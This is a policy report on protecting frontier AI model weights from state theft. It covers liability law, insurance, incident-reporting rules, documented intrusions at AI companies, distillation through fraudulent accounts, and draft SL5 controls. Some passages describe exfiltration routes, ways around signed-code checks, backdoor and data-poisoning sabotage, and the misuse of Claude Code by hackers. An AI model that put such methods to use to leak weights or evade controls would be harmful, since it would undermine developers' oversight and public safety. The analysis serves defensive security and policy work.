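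Supporters of this approach think a developer knows its own systems better than any agency and can change its defenses faster than an agency can change a rule. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan recalls taking a similar view in 2024, when he argued that tort law, which lets injured people claim damages, was the best way to regulate AI. He still defends liability, but now thinks developers also need binding rules in advance, because highly dangerous capabilities are emerging.

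### Suing over a stolen model

Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies a model and removes its safeguards, and hackers then use the copy to shut down several American hospitals, killing patients. American law generally protects foreign states from lawsuits over such deaths, and the hackers are out of reach, so the patients' families sue the developer.

Their best claim would be negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the deaths by that failure. Ramakrishnan explains that product liability would not help because it covers harm from things a company sells or distributes, and a model stolen from storage was neither sold nor distributed. Negligence would also apply if a foreign adversary intercepted a copy on its way to the government for classified testing.

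The closest precedent he cites for the duty of care is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), in which the Florida Supreme Court recognized that whoever possesses anthrax has a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Courts sometimes refuse to hold a defendant responsible for another person's crime, but they often do not when the criminal stole something dangerous from the defendant and the harm is both severe and highly foreseeable.

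The thief's crime would not necessarily relieve the developer of responsibility either. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, states that if the risk of a crime is part of what makes conduct negligent, the crime does not prevent liability. The purpose of protecting weights is to stop thieves, and a developer that has publicly warned about foreign spies would struggle to argue that a theft was unforeseeable. The developer would have a better defense if the spies kept the model for two years and then passed it to a criminal group, or if the model was not especially dangerous.

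Causation is much harder to prove. The families would have to show that better security would have stopped the spies, that the hackers used this particular model, and that they could not have carried out the attack without it.

Courts sometimes relax the requirement that plaintiffs prove better care would have prevented the harm. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a crewman last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing. Nobody could prove that a search would have saved the man, but the court ordered full damages. A jury might likewise find against a careless developer without proof that SL4 defenses would have stopped this particular operation.

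Courts would find it harder to help establish which model the hackers used. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep logs, but a thief's logs are abroad and secret. The hackers might have used the stolen copy, another company's model or an open-weight one. In lawsuits over DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who had taken it, courts let plaintiffs who could not identify the manufacturer recover from several companies according to their market shares. But all those companies had sold the drug, whereas most AI developers might have had no model stolen. American intelligence agencies might know where the hackers' model came from and still refuse to tell a court.

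Liability also does very little to preserve the American lead. If China used a stolen model only to speed up its own AI research, nobody would have an injury to sue over.

### Strict liability and the bills in Congress

Negligence also works badly when no reasonable defense would have stopped the attacker. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, makes this point about AI behavior that nobody can predict or prevent. Theft by a top-priority state operation is similar, since no developer can reach SL5. Weil favors strict liability, under which a developer pays whether or not it was careless.

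Ramakrishnan replies that a court can find the activity itself unreasonable. He cites a British judge's view that if cricket at a particular ground seriously endangers other people, nobody should play it there. By the same reasoning, a jury could find a developer careless for creating a very dangerous model that it had no way to protect.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would impose strict liability for catastrophes such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage. A developer that published its weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm that occurred within five years. The bill does not mention stolen weights, but its general rule covers "all catastrophic harm caused by a frontier AI model", which seems to include harm from a stolen copy. If so, a developer whose weights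 were stolen by spies could be liable for longer than one that published them. Plaintiffs would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but it could still dispute causation by arguing that its role was too remote from the harm.

Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer as an AI model's manufacturer unless someone else substantially and unforeseeably altered it. The developer would probably still count as the manufacturer if a spy stripped out the safeguards, because that change is substantial but foreseeable.

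Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability ignores the benefits a risky activity brings to other people. For example, a published model might help defenders more than hackers, but strict liability could discourage its developer from releasing it. This is a good reason for caution about applying strict liability to published models but a weak one for stolen models, because the time and money saved through poor security mainly benefit the company.

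The federal proposals are less definite. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the CLAIM Act, a bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue the companies that build AI. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a "duty of care" in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a duty to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, but *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) uses the term for a power that would let the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

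Developers might owe a duty of that kind only to the government, which would leave victims with no new right to sue. A duty about product design also might not cover the security of a data center or the loyalty of its staff. The negotiators wanted to override state AI laws but had not published a text by mid-September. If the final text also overrode state negligence claims, victims could have fewer rights than they do now.

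Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This provision suits cases where a model breaks into another company's systems during a test, but it is poorly suited to stolen models, because a foreign service that uses one for a cyberattack intends the attack. The sponsors have emphasized regulation more than lawsuits. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said "No industry gets to police itself" and promised civil penalties and emergency powers to stop dangerous models.

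### When the harm exceeds the developer's assets

Even if victims could prove everything, a company cannot pay more than it has. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer that has $5 billion in assets, faces a possible $200 billion catastrophe, and can choose one of three safety programs. The table uses his figures, adds the option of doing nothing, and assumes the catastrophe follows a theft for which the developer is strictly liable.

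| Program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Developer's expected liability | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

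Expected harm is the chance of catastrophe multiplied by $200 billion. Expected liability is the same chance multiplied by $5 billion, the most the developer can pay. The comprehensive program is best for society, because its cost and the remaining expected harm come to $400 million, compared with about $2 billion for the basic program. But the developer would choose the basic program, because nearly all the benefit of upgrading would go to other people. Upgrading would cost the developer another $190 million and reduce its expected liability by only $45 million.

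Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives developers better incentives than strict liability, because a developer that takes enough care can avoid liability altogether. On his figures, a developer would adopt the advanced program if courts accepted it as reasonable care. That program would cost $50 million with no liability, while the basic program would cost $60 million once the risk of liability is included. But if courts required the comprehensive program, which costs $200 million, the developer would still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

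The difficulty of proving causation weakens the incentives further. Suppose victims could trace the harm to the stolen model in only one case out of ten. Under strict liability, the developer's cheapest choice would then be to do nothing, at an expected cost of $10 million. Even a company rich enough to pay the full $200 billion would stop at the advanced program.

The leading developers have far more than $5 billion, so they would take a possible $200 billion judgment seriously, but the problem arises for them with larger catastrophes. If every sum in the example were 100 times larger, a company with $500 billion would face a possible $20 trillion harm, on the scale of a terrible pandemic. The comprehensive program would cost $20 billion, which is within the range Nevo expects for full-scale SL5 sites, and the company would again choose the basic program.

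The threat of a ruinous judgment can even make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that a developer expecting to go bankrupt has little left to lose, so it may take more risks in the hope of earning enough to survive.

### What insurance could add

A company pays for insurance from the start, while a lawsuit comes years after a theft. An insurer, unlike a regulator, loses its own money if it misjudges the risk. It estimates the chance and size of a loss, inspects the company's defenses and charges less if they are good. It can also refuse to cover a company that leaves copies of its model weights poorly protected.

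The discount depends on how much of the loss the policy covers. In Ramakrishnan's example, full cover for the $200 billion harm would cost about $2 billion with the basic program and $200 million with the comprehensive one, before the insurer's expenses and profit. That saving would easily pay for the extra $190 million that the comprehensive program costs. If the policy covered only $1 billion, the premium would fall from $10 million to $1 million, which would not justify the extra spending. A company also has little reason to insure itself against losses larger than its assets, since bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. A legislature that wanted premiums to reflect these losses would have to make the insurance compulsory.

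Companies' actual cover is small by comparison. Press reports in October 2025 put OpenAI's insurance for new AI risks at no more than $300 million. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. Some insurers are starting to cover AI risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in 2025, combines insurance with audits against its own standard, AIUC-1. But its product is for businesses worried about what an AI agent might do, such as leak customer data, not for developers trying to protect their weights from a foreign state.

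State attackers pose a particular problem for insurance because insurers try to avoid covering wars. Since March 2023, Lloyd's of London, a large market for specialist insurance, has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. Secretly copying a model file might not meet that description, but a later attack on the power grid using the stolen model probably would. Individual policies can exclude more than Lloyd's requires.

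Whether insurance covers a state attack depends heavily on the policy's wording. In 2023, a New Jersey appeals court ruled that an older war exclusion did not let insurers refuse a claim by the drug company Merck. Merck had lost about $1.4 billion to NotPetya, malware that the US government attributed to the Russian military. If a policy does exclude state attacks, a developer that has been robbed has a reason not to investigate thoroughly who did it.

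Insurers also have little to base their prices on, because there is almost no public record of claims from stolen frontier models. They could use expert estimates and simulated attacks, as they do for some other rare disasters, but a large error could bankrupt an insurer. They would also have trouble spreading the risk, since there are only a few frontier developers and one software flaw could expose several of them at once.

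Nuclear power shows how a government can deal with losses too large for one insurer. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators carry private insurance, now about $500 million per site, and contribute to a shared pool if an accident exceeds that coverage. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at that total. AI developers could form a similar pool, giving each a reason to check on the others. But the nuclear industry also has a federal regulator that sets detailed safety and security rules, so it is not a precedent for relying on insurance alone. In a forthcoming article cited by Ramakrishnan, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw lessons from cybersecurity and, like him, doubt that liability and insurance can be the main way to govern AI safety.

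### Reporting a theft

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the theft of a model would often not count as one. FPF notes that the three states' definitions require actual harm, such as death or injury. If a spy copied a model and nobody got hurt, the developer would not have to report it under any of these laws.

The main U.S. House texts of 2026 removed this condition. The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and their modification or theft. In Europe, the AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm it causes, but the voluntary code of practice specifically includes the theft of weights.

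| Law or proposal | Covers a theft that has injured nobody | Normal deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No | 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | No | 72 hours | Office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | No | 72 hours | State authorities |
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Yes | 15 days | CAISI |
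| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes | 72 hours | Under Secretary of Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for serious breaches | 5 days | AI Office |

California's law and both House texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, that urgent report goes to a law enforcement agency.

Most of the information in a FRONTIER Act report would stay secret. The Under Secretary would have to limit access to staff who needed the information, and Congress would receive only anonymized totals once a year, starting in 2028. The reporting provisions do not require the developer to warn the public or its competitors, even though the same spies might be targeting those competitors. State attorneys general could request the reports, which would help with enforcement. A developer that failed to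 report would face a fine of up to $1 million a day.

Even a legal duty to report may not produce many reports. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software packages. OpenAI has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal that happened a month later. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the scope of the duty is unclear. In the United States, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its co-signers told the Senate that AI companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models.

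A developer might also never discover the theft. In 2023, Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of senior American officials. The State Department noticed the intrusion and told Microsoft. The following year, a federal review board found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Model weights are far larger than a key, so copying them should be easier to notice, especially if the company limits outgoing data as RAND recommends. A company without such limits would be easier to steal from and less likely to discover the theft.

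The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period starts only when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer that does not investigate may therefore never have to report anything. Liability strengthens the incentive not to investigate, because an investigation can produce the evidence that victims need. Ramakrishnan finds this effect especially worrying in AI because society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks.

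Published details of security measures can help attackers, some much more than others. A list of suppliers, building plans or the exact settings of a monitoring system would save a spy time. A spy would gain far less from knowing that a company aims for SL3 and that outside testers broke in twice last year, but an investor or customer would learn a great deal from it. The FRONTIER Act would let companies redact published documents to protect their cybersecurity, as long as they explained the redactions and gave the Under Secretary the full version. This would keep the details from ordinary hackers but put several companies' secrets in one government office.

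Some proposals would reward disclosure in a way that weakens liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, which OpenAI supported, would shield developers from liability for certain catastrophes if they published safety reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. The shield could therefore cover a negligent developer. Negligence is the most likely basis for a claim over stolen weights, so a developer that published a report on how it protects its weights could lose much of its financial reason to protect them.

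### Adding these tools to a mandate

People who prefer liability and disclosure are right that regulators also lack knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the main requirements in OpenAI's proposed federal framework, including third-party audits, depend on methods that do not yet exist. An agency that required SL4 would face a similar problem, and it would need to update any list of controls frequently.

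Juries and insurers know even less about frontier models than a specialized agency would. Ramakrishnan warns that plaintiffs may struggle to find expert witnesses, because many independent specialists used to work for the developers, and some probably still own shares in them. A court has the advantage of judging a particular theft after investigators have studied it, but the thief already has the model by then.

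A penalty for weak defenses avoids several problems with liability, because a regulator can impose it before a theft and without tracing any harm. In Ramakrishnan's example, a fine of just over $145 million for anything less than the comprehensive program would make that program the developer's cheapest choice. The maximum fine in S. 5616, $1 million a day, would exceed that amount in five months. The regulator would still need to discover that the defenses were weak, and the fine would have to be larger for a larger company facing more expensive requirements.

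Liability could encourage developers to do more than the legal minimum. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defense, so a company that met an SL3 requirement could still be liable if it ignored an obvious threat from a state.

Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could also consider making developers pay extra damages if they failed to investigate or disclose a harmful incident, or if they had not hired independent auditors. Another suggestion is to make executives personally liable after a catastrophe if they failed to use a precaution that a comparable developer had adopted. This rule would be particularly useful for security against state attackers. If one company installed hardware limits on outgoing data, its competitors' executives would have a strong reason to do the same. However, companies might also become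 more secretive about their defenses.

Incident reports would help a regulator keep the required standard up to date, and anonymized versions would give insurers some of the data they lack. To make companies more willing to report, Congress could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself in court but let them obtain the underlying facts in other ways. American aviation already offers a limited protection of this kind, and pilots who promptly report certain unintentional violations can avoid a penalty. AI developers should lose the protection if they hide a theft or delay reporting it, since a late warning gives the thief more time to use the model.

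## Whether protecting model weights would stop a rival state

Proposals to make developers withstand state attackers assume that a rival state would steal a frontier model's weights if it could, and that preventing the theft would matter. No government or developer has publicly confirmed such a theft. The second assumption is not obvious, because a rival can also copy a model through its outputs, learn the developer's methods, hire the developer's staff, or wait some months for an open-weight model that is about as good.

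### Known thefts and intrusions

| Incident | Who did it | What they obtained | Model weights | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–2023 | An engineer with secret ties to Chinese AI companies | Files on AI chips and data centers | No | Convicted in January 2026 |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | A hacker whom OpenAI thought was acting alone | Employees' discussions of research | No | No public charges |
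| Meta, March 2023 | Someone who leaked a model that Meta had shared with researchers | The LLaMA model | Yes | Copies spread online |
| Mistral, January 2024 | A customer's employee | A version of a Mistral model | Yes | Copies spread online |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Allegedly an engineer; any state role is unproven | Unclear; a hidden device could record meetings | No sign of it, according to OpenAI | Pleaded not guilty |
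| Anthropic, October 2026 | Security researchers at Cathedral | Personnel and sales data, internal messages | No, according to Anthropic | Anthropic cut off their access |

The Google case comes closest to state theft of AI secrets. In March 2024 the Department of Justice charged the engineer, Linwei Ding, with moving trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese companies. He had pasted the material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. A jury later convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The espionage conviction required proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that China's government directed him.

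On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found a recording device behind the television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested an engineer, a Saudi national, on October 9, and the case is still before the courts. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), people in that room often discussed unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government. The Associated Press' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (2026) reports that the complaint does not explain what he wanted the recordings for.

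Prosecutors allege that a member of the Saudi royal family was recruiting an OpenAI engineer for an AI initiative, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), which summarizes reporting by WIRED. But the engineer is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He pleaded not guilty in November, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026). Better protection for weights would have made no difference here, because a microphone can record someone explaining a new training method even if the weights are secure.

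States recruit employees of American technology companies. In August 2022 a jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, he and a colleague gave Saudi officials private information about users, including dissidents. The case has no bearing on whether the OpenAI engineer is guilty.

Four former employees of the Department of Government Efficiency founded the startup Cathedral in 2026. Its AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software. The agents reached salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity and that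 Cathedral overstated the implications for national security. It also said it had no evidence that anyone else had exploited the flaws, according to *EEUU* (Crónica Viva, 2026).

The episode is poor evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights, unless Cathedral tried to reach them and failed. It is much better evidence that a small team can reach information about a developer's research and staff. A foreign recruiter could use salary data to decide whom to approach.

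### Why a theft could stay secret

No theft of model weights by a state has been confirmed, but one could have gone undetected or undisclosed. Copying a file leaves the original in place, and a state that used the copy only for its own research would show little sign of having it. A developer that noticed the theft might keep quiet, since US state laws on incident reporting do not cover a theft that has injured nobody. An intelligence agency might also keep quiet to hide how it knew. The public learned of the 2023 break-in at OpenAI more than a year later, from The New York Times.

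Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state has stolen a frontier model. If such a theft had a one in five chance of becoming public by now, hearing of none should lower their estimate only to about 44 percent. If the chance was four in five, their estimate should fall to about 17 percent. The smaller drop is probably closer to the truth, since RAND's experts thought most such attacks stay secret.

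Chinese companies have gone to a lot of trouble to copy American models through their outputs. This is some evidence that they don't have the weights, which would make such copying largely unnecessary. But an intelligence service might keep a stolen model for its own use and to avoid revealing the theft. The case that states will steal weights therefore depends mainly on their motives and on what they have stolen from other industries, such as F-35 designs.

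### Copying a model through its outputs

A rival can distill a model without its weights by sending it large numbers of prompts through customer accounts. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts designed to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini models, and OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models.

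Collecting a model's answers is cheap by the standards of espionage. If the 16 million answers in the campaigns against Anthropic averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would have cost about $480,000 at $15 per million tokens. That is about a twentieth of the budget RAND assumes for one standard operation by a leading state cyber unit.

The companies making these accusations have an interest in saying that competitors copied them, and their accounts do not show how much the copying helped. A distilled model learns only from the answers its trainers collect, and the trainers still need a capable model of their own to start from. Developers can also block suspicious accounts and hide most of a model's reasoning from customers.

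A developer that sells access to a model has to answer its customers' prompts, so even perfect protection of the weights would not stop a rival from using those answers to copy the model. Congress could instead try to deter such copying, as the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would.

### Algorithmic insights and hiring

A state that wants to build its own frontier models may value a developer's methods more than any single model, because it can apply a stolen method to every later model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

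Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model further using people's judgments of its answers. Someone who had stolen the technique before its publication could have made every language model they trained afterward much more useful, even though the theft would not have given them a working model.

Insights are hard to contain because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and some are very small. Experts at a RAND workshop said the central idea of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack techniques, six of them specific to insights. The experts considered several of the 44 feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed passwords and approaching former employees.

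The report defines five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5), which use the same classes of attacker as RAND's levels for weights.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection on important devices |
| ISL2 | Professional opportunists | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
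| ISL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Formal compartments for research; monitoring of staff behavior; no personal devices for research |
| ISL4 | Standard state operations | Soundproof, radio-shielded rooms; strict travel rules; technical barriers that stop even administrators from crossing compartments |
| ISL5 | Top-priority state operations | Cleared staff; no remote work; nobody in more than one top compartment; living quarters on site |

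Each level assumes that the developer already protects its weights to a suitable standard. The top two levels would change how researchers live as well as how they work. Some experts from traditional cybersecurity doubted that the more advanced physical measures were necessary or worth the cost, while those from the intelligence community mostly considered them essential.

A law that covered only weights could leave a developer with SL4 protection for its weights and ISL2 for its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a company might reasonably choose that combination if its weights were the more likely target. But it would be a poor choice against a state that mainly wanted to speed up its own research.

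Even strict secrecy would not stop people from changing jobs. California, where several leading developers are based, generally does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. In December 2025 the Chinese company Tencent named Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, its chief AI scientist. There is no suggestion that he took any secrets, but a researcher's judgment about which experiments are worth running is valuable to a new employer even if the researcher brings no secrets.

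A stolen method is also of little use to a thief without the computing power, data and engineers to apply it, and some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them. DeepSeek shows what a well-equipped company can do with good methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that its models were competitive with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computing power. But the $5.6 million often cited as its training cost covered only the final training run, and analysts have estimated that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware.

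### The length of the lead

Protecting weights can keep a rival behind only until it catches up by other means. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The best open-weight models now come from China and are some months behind the frontier. With a seven-month gap, a state that stole a newly released American model would get roughly what it could otherwise build or download seven months later.

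Security is more useful against a state that would steal repeatedly. A state that stole every new model soon after training would stay almost level with the developer. Stopping all these thefts would preserve the seven-month gap for as long as the security worked, while stopping a single theft would preserve it for only one model. Even a single delay can be useful. For example, if a new model is very good at finding software flaws, defenders could use those months to fix those flaws before an open-weight model can find them.

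Opponents can argue that a mandate centered on weights would be poor value. Developers would pay heavily to protect one asset, and a state that could not steal it would put more effort into distillation, recruitment and listening devices. Protecting the weights would then preserve only the part of the lead that these cheaper methods could not erase.

The expert rankings in Gekker and colleagues give this argument some indirect support. Gekker and colleagues list a tamper-resistant module for weights among their ten most important projects, but it was not among the six that the experts considered most cost-effective. Those six included incident-response plans and better specifications for simulated attacks. The ranking suggests that some cheaper work should come first, but it does not show that a mandate would fail, because it compares research projects rather than laws.

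### What the other routes do not provide

The argument about value depends on the other routes being close substitutes for theft, and in some respects they are not. A stolen model works as soon as the thief has the computers to run it, and it has all the original's abilities, including ones nobody would think to ask about in a distillation campaign. The thief can also see the model's full reasoning and the probability it gives to each possible next word, and could use these to distill it into another model much more effectively than a customer could.

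A thief who runs a stolen model also escapes the developer's oversight. In November 2025, as Chowdhary notes, Anthropic said that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic could detect the hackers and close their accounts only because they were using its service.

The best reply to the argument from distillation is that outsiders cannot prompt a model its developer has not released. Thiergart and colleagues expect that, as AI research becomes automated, more of the value of frontier models will come from research inside the company than from customers. If a developer used a model internally for five months before releasing it, a rival that depended on distillation could not begin until then.

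Automated research could also make each month of the lead more valuable. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a seven-month lead reduces the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 1.9. If automated researchers tripled the pace of discovery, the same lead would reduce it by a factor of almost 7. A state that stole the automated researcher could start making such gains itself, though it would need a great deal of computing power to run many copies.

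This strengthens the case for security around unreleased models, but not for protecting the weights alone. An automated researcher would produce a stream of new methods, and a spy who copied its reports every week might not need the model. A thief inside the company could also distill the model from its outputs, which is one reason the draft SL5 standard covers outputs.

A rival might also want to hold a developer back rather than catch up with it. Its agents could alter the weights, plant a backdoor or corrupt the training data. Distillation, hiring and open-weight models are no substitute for sabotage, so their availability doesn't weaken the case for guarding against it. California's law covers tampering with weights, but an attacker can corrupt the data before training without touching them. Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers isolate outside data until software and people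 have checked it, but acknowledge that reliable detection is an unsolved research problem.

### Findings that would change the assessment

A confirmed state theft of frontier weights would show that the threat is real, but opponents could still say that the thief gained only a few months. Comparing a frontier model with a distilled copy on AI research tasks would be more informative. If the copy did nearly as well on standard benchmarks but much worse at research, opponents would have to concede that distillation was a poor substitute for the weights. They should also reconsider if developers began keeping their best models private for a year or more, because rivals would then have far less to copy.

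Supporters of a weight-centered mandate should change their minds if rivals repeatedly matched unreleased models within weeks and investigators found no sign of stolen weights, or if investigators traced most of a rival's progress to leaked methods and former employees. A developer that voluntarily reached SL4 would provide another test. If Chinese companies continued to match its models as quickly as they matched those of less secure developers, protecting the weights would probably have done little to preserve its lead, although it could still have kept dangerous models away from people who would misuse them.

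## Whether state-level security can be built and verified

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that a developer would probably need help from the national-security community to achieve it. The necessary engineering had not been done, but everything in RAND's SL5 benchmark could in principle be built, because RAND left out any measure that required novel research or whose feasibility was unknown. RAND judged that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

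Some of the missing technology has since reached the market. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored confidential computing, in which a chip isolates data from the rest of the machine even while processing it, but it was not ready for production use in mid-2024. Gekker and colleagues report that major cloud providers and chip makers now offer it. However, its makers did not design it to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable states, and most of the work so far protects models while they answer questions, not during training.

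Attackers have also become faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a mid-2026 essay on frontier developers' defenses, reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it has fallen from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. A company that takes a week to install an update is now too slow, though that would have been fast enough in 2022.

Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about one year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and active government support. Counting from 2026, that means 2031 at the earliest, at least two years after the SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029. Both groups include people who know the developers' systems well, so the task force's date is better read as a goal than a forecast.

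### Where developers stand

Public estimates of developers' current security levels are informed guesses. In *Security*, a conference talk in May 2025, the task force's co-leader, Thiergart, put most frontier developers at the end of SL2 and on their way to SL3. She thought a few advanced ones might be starting on SL4 and that some were much further behind. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post from later that year, put OpenAI slightly above SL2. It accepted Google DeepMind's statement that it had implemented SL2, but called xAI's claim to be safe from motivated non-state thieves "very implausible".

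By mid-2026, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers' security at roughly SL3, with some measures that belong to SL4. Its examples come from Anthropic, which allows only approved programs to run on certain machines and limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. Anthropic enforces this limit in its network, but SL4 requires enforcing it in hardware.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. The company aimed these controls mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. The *Anthropic Frontier Safety Roadmap* acknowledges that the company must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness in areas including security.

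Recent lapses suggest that even SL3 may be too high a rating. In March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system revealed information about Anthropic's Mythos Preview model early, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its Claude Code tool. In April, a group of unauthorized users reached the model through access Anthropic had given a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which describes these incidents, does not report that anyone copied weights. But SL3 is supposed to cover suppliers and insiders, and the contractor's access was a weakness of that kind.

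If these estimates are about right, developers moved up roughly one level in a year. They may need more than two years to reach SL5, because the upper levels require new buildings and chips as well as better use of existing tools.

### A sealed network with enclaves inside it

The best evidence on whether anyone could build SL5 is the task force's draft standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published in March 2026 and updated on June 4. Full compliance with the draft would fall short of SL5 because its 43 controls cover only measures that take years to prepare. A developer would also need most of the controls in existing government baselines for high-security systems, which the task force plans to map in later versions.

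The outer layer is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system, used for developing, training and internally running the most sensitive models. It can include several buildings, even a city office, joined by encrypted links. Each link passes through two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Training data and other outside files stay in a physically separate staging area until they pass screening.

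This sealed network contains "Weight Enclaves", which hold every system that directly handles a covered model's weights. Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. Researchers elsewhere on the network can query the model without having access to the weights file.

Only code that has passed testing and carries a valid cryptographic signature can run in an enclave. The AI chips check the signature, which an intruder cannot forge without a secret key. The rule bans interactive programming inside the enclave, so researchers can't experiment on the model line by line. Experiments that AI models write for themselves run on confined machines outside the enclave, where the rules on code are looser.

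Even if every program is signed, an attacker who controls the server could run approved operations in an unapproved order to leak data. One possible fix is firmware that accepts operations only in an approved sequence, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Another is to merge many operations into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing. This avoids waiting for chip makers but may be harder to program. Thiergart and colleagues do not yet know whether either method is practical for training and running frontier models.

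### The limit on outgoing data

Like RAND's SL4 benchmark, the draft puts a physical cap on how fast data can leave an enclave. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that such a cap might protect the weights even from an attacker who controlled every server running the model, and that it would be relatively simple to enforce.

A model with a trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes. At 1 megabyte per second, a full copy takes 2 million seconds, or about 23 days. A thief could shorten this by rounding each parameter to half a byte, which reduces the file to 0.5 terabytes.

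| Cap on outgoing data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time to copy 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 6 days |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 7.6 months | 58 days |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |
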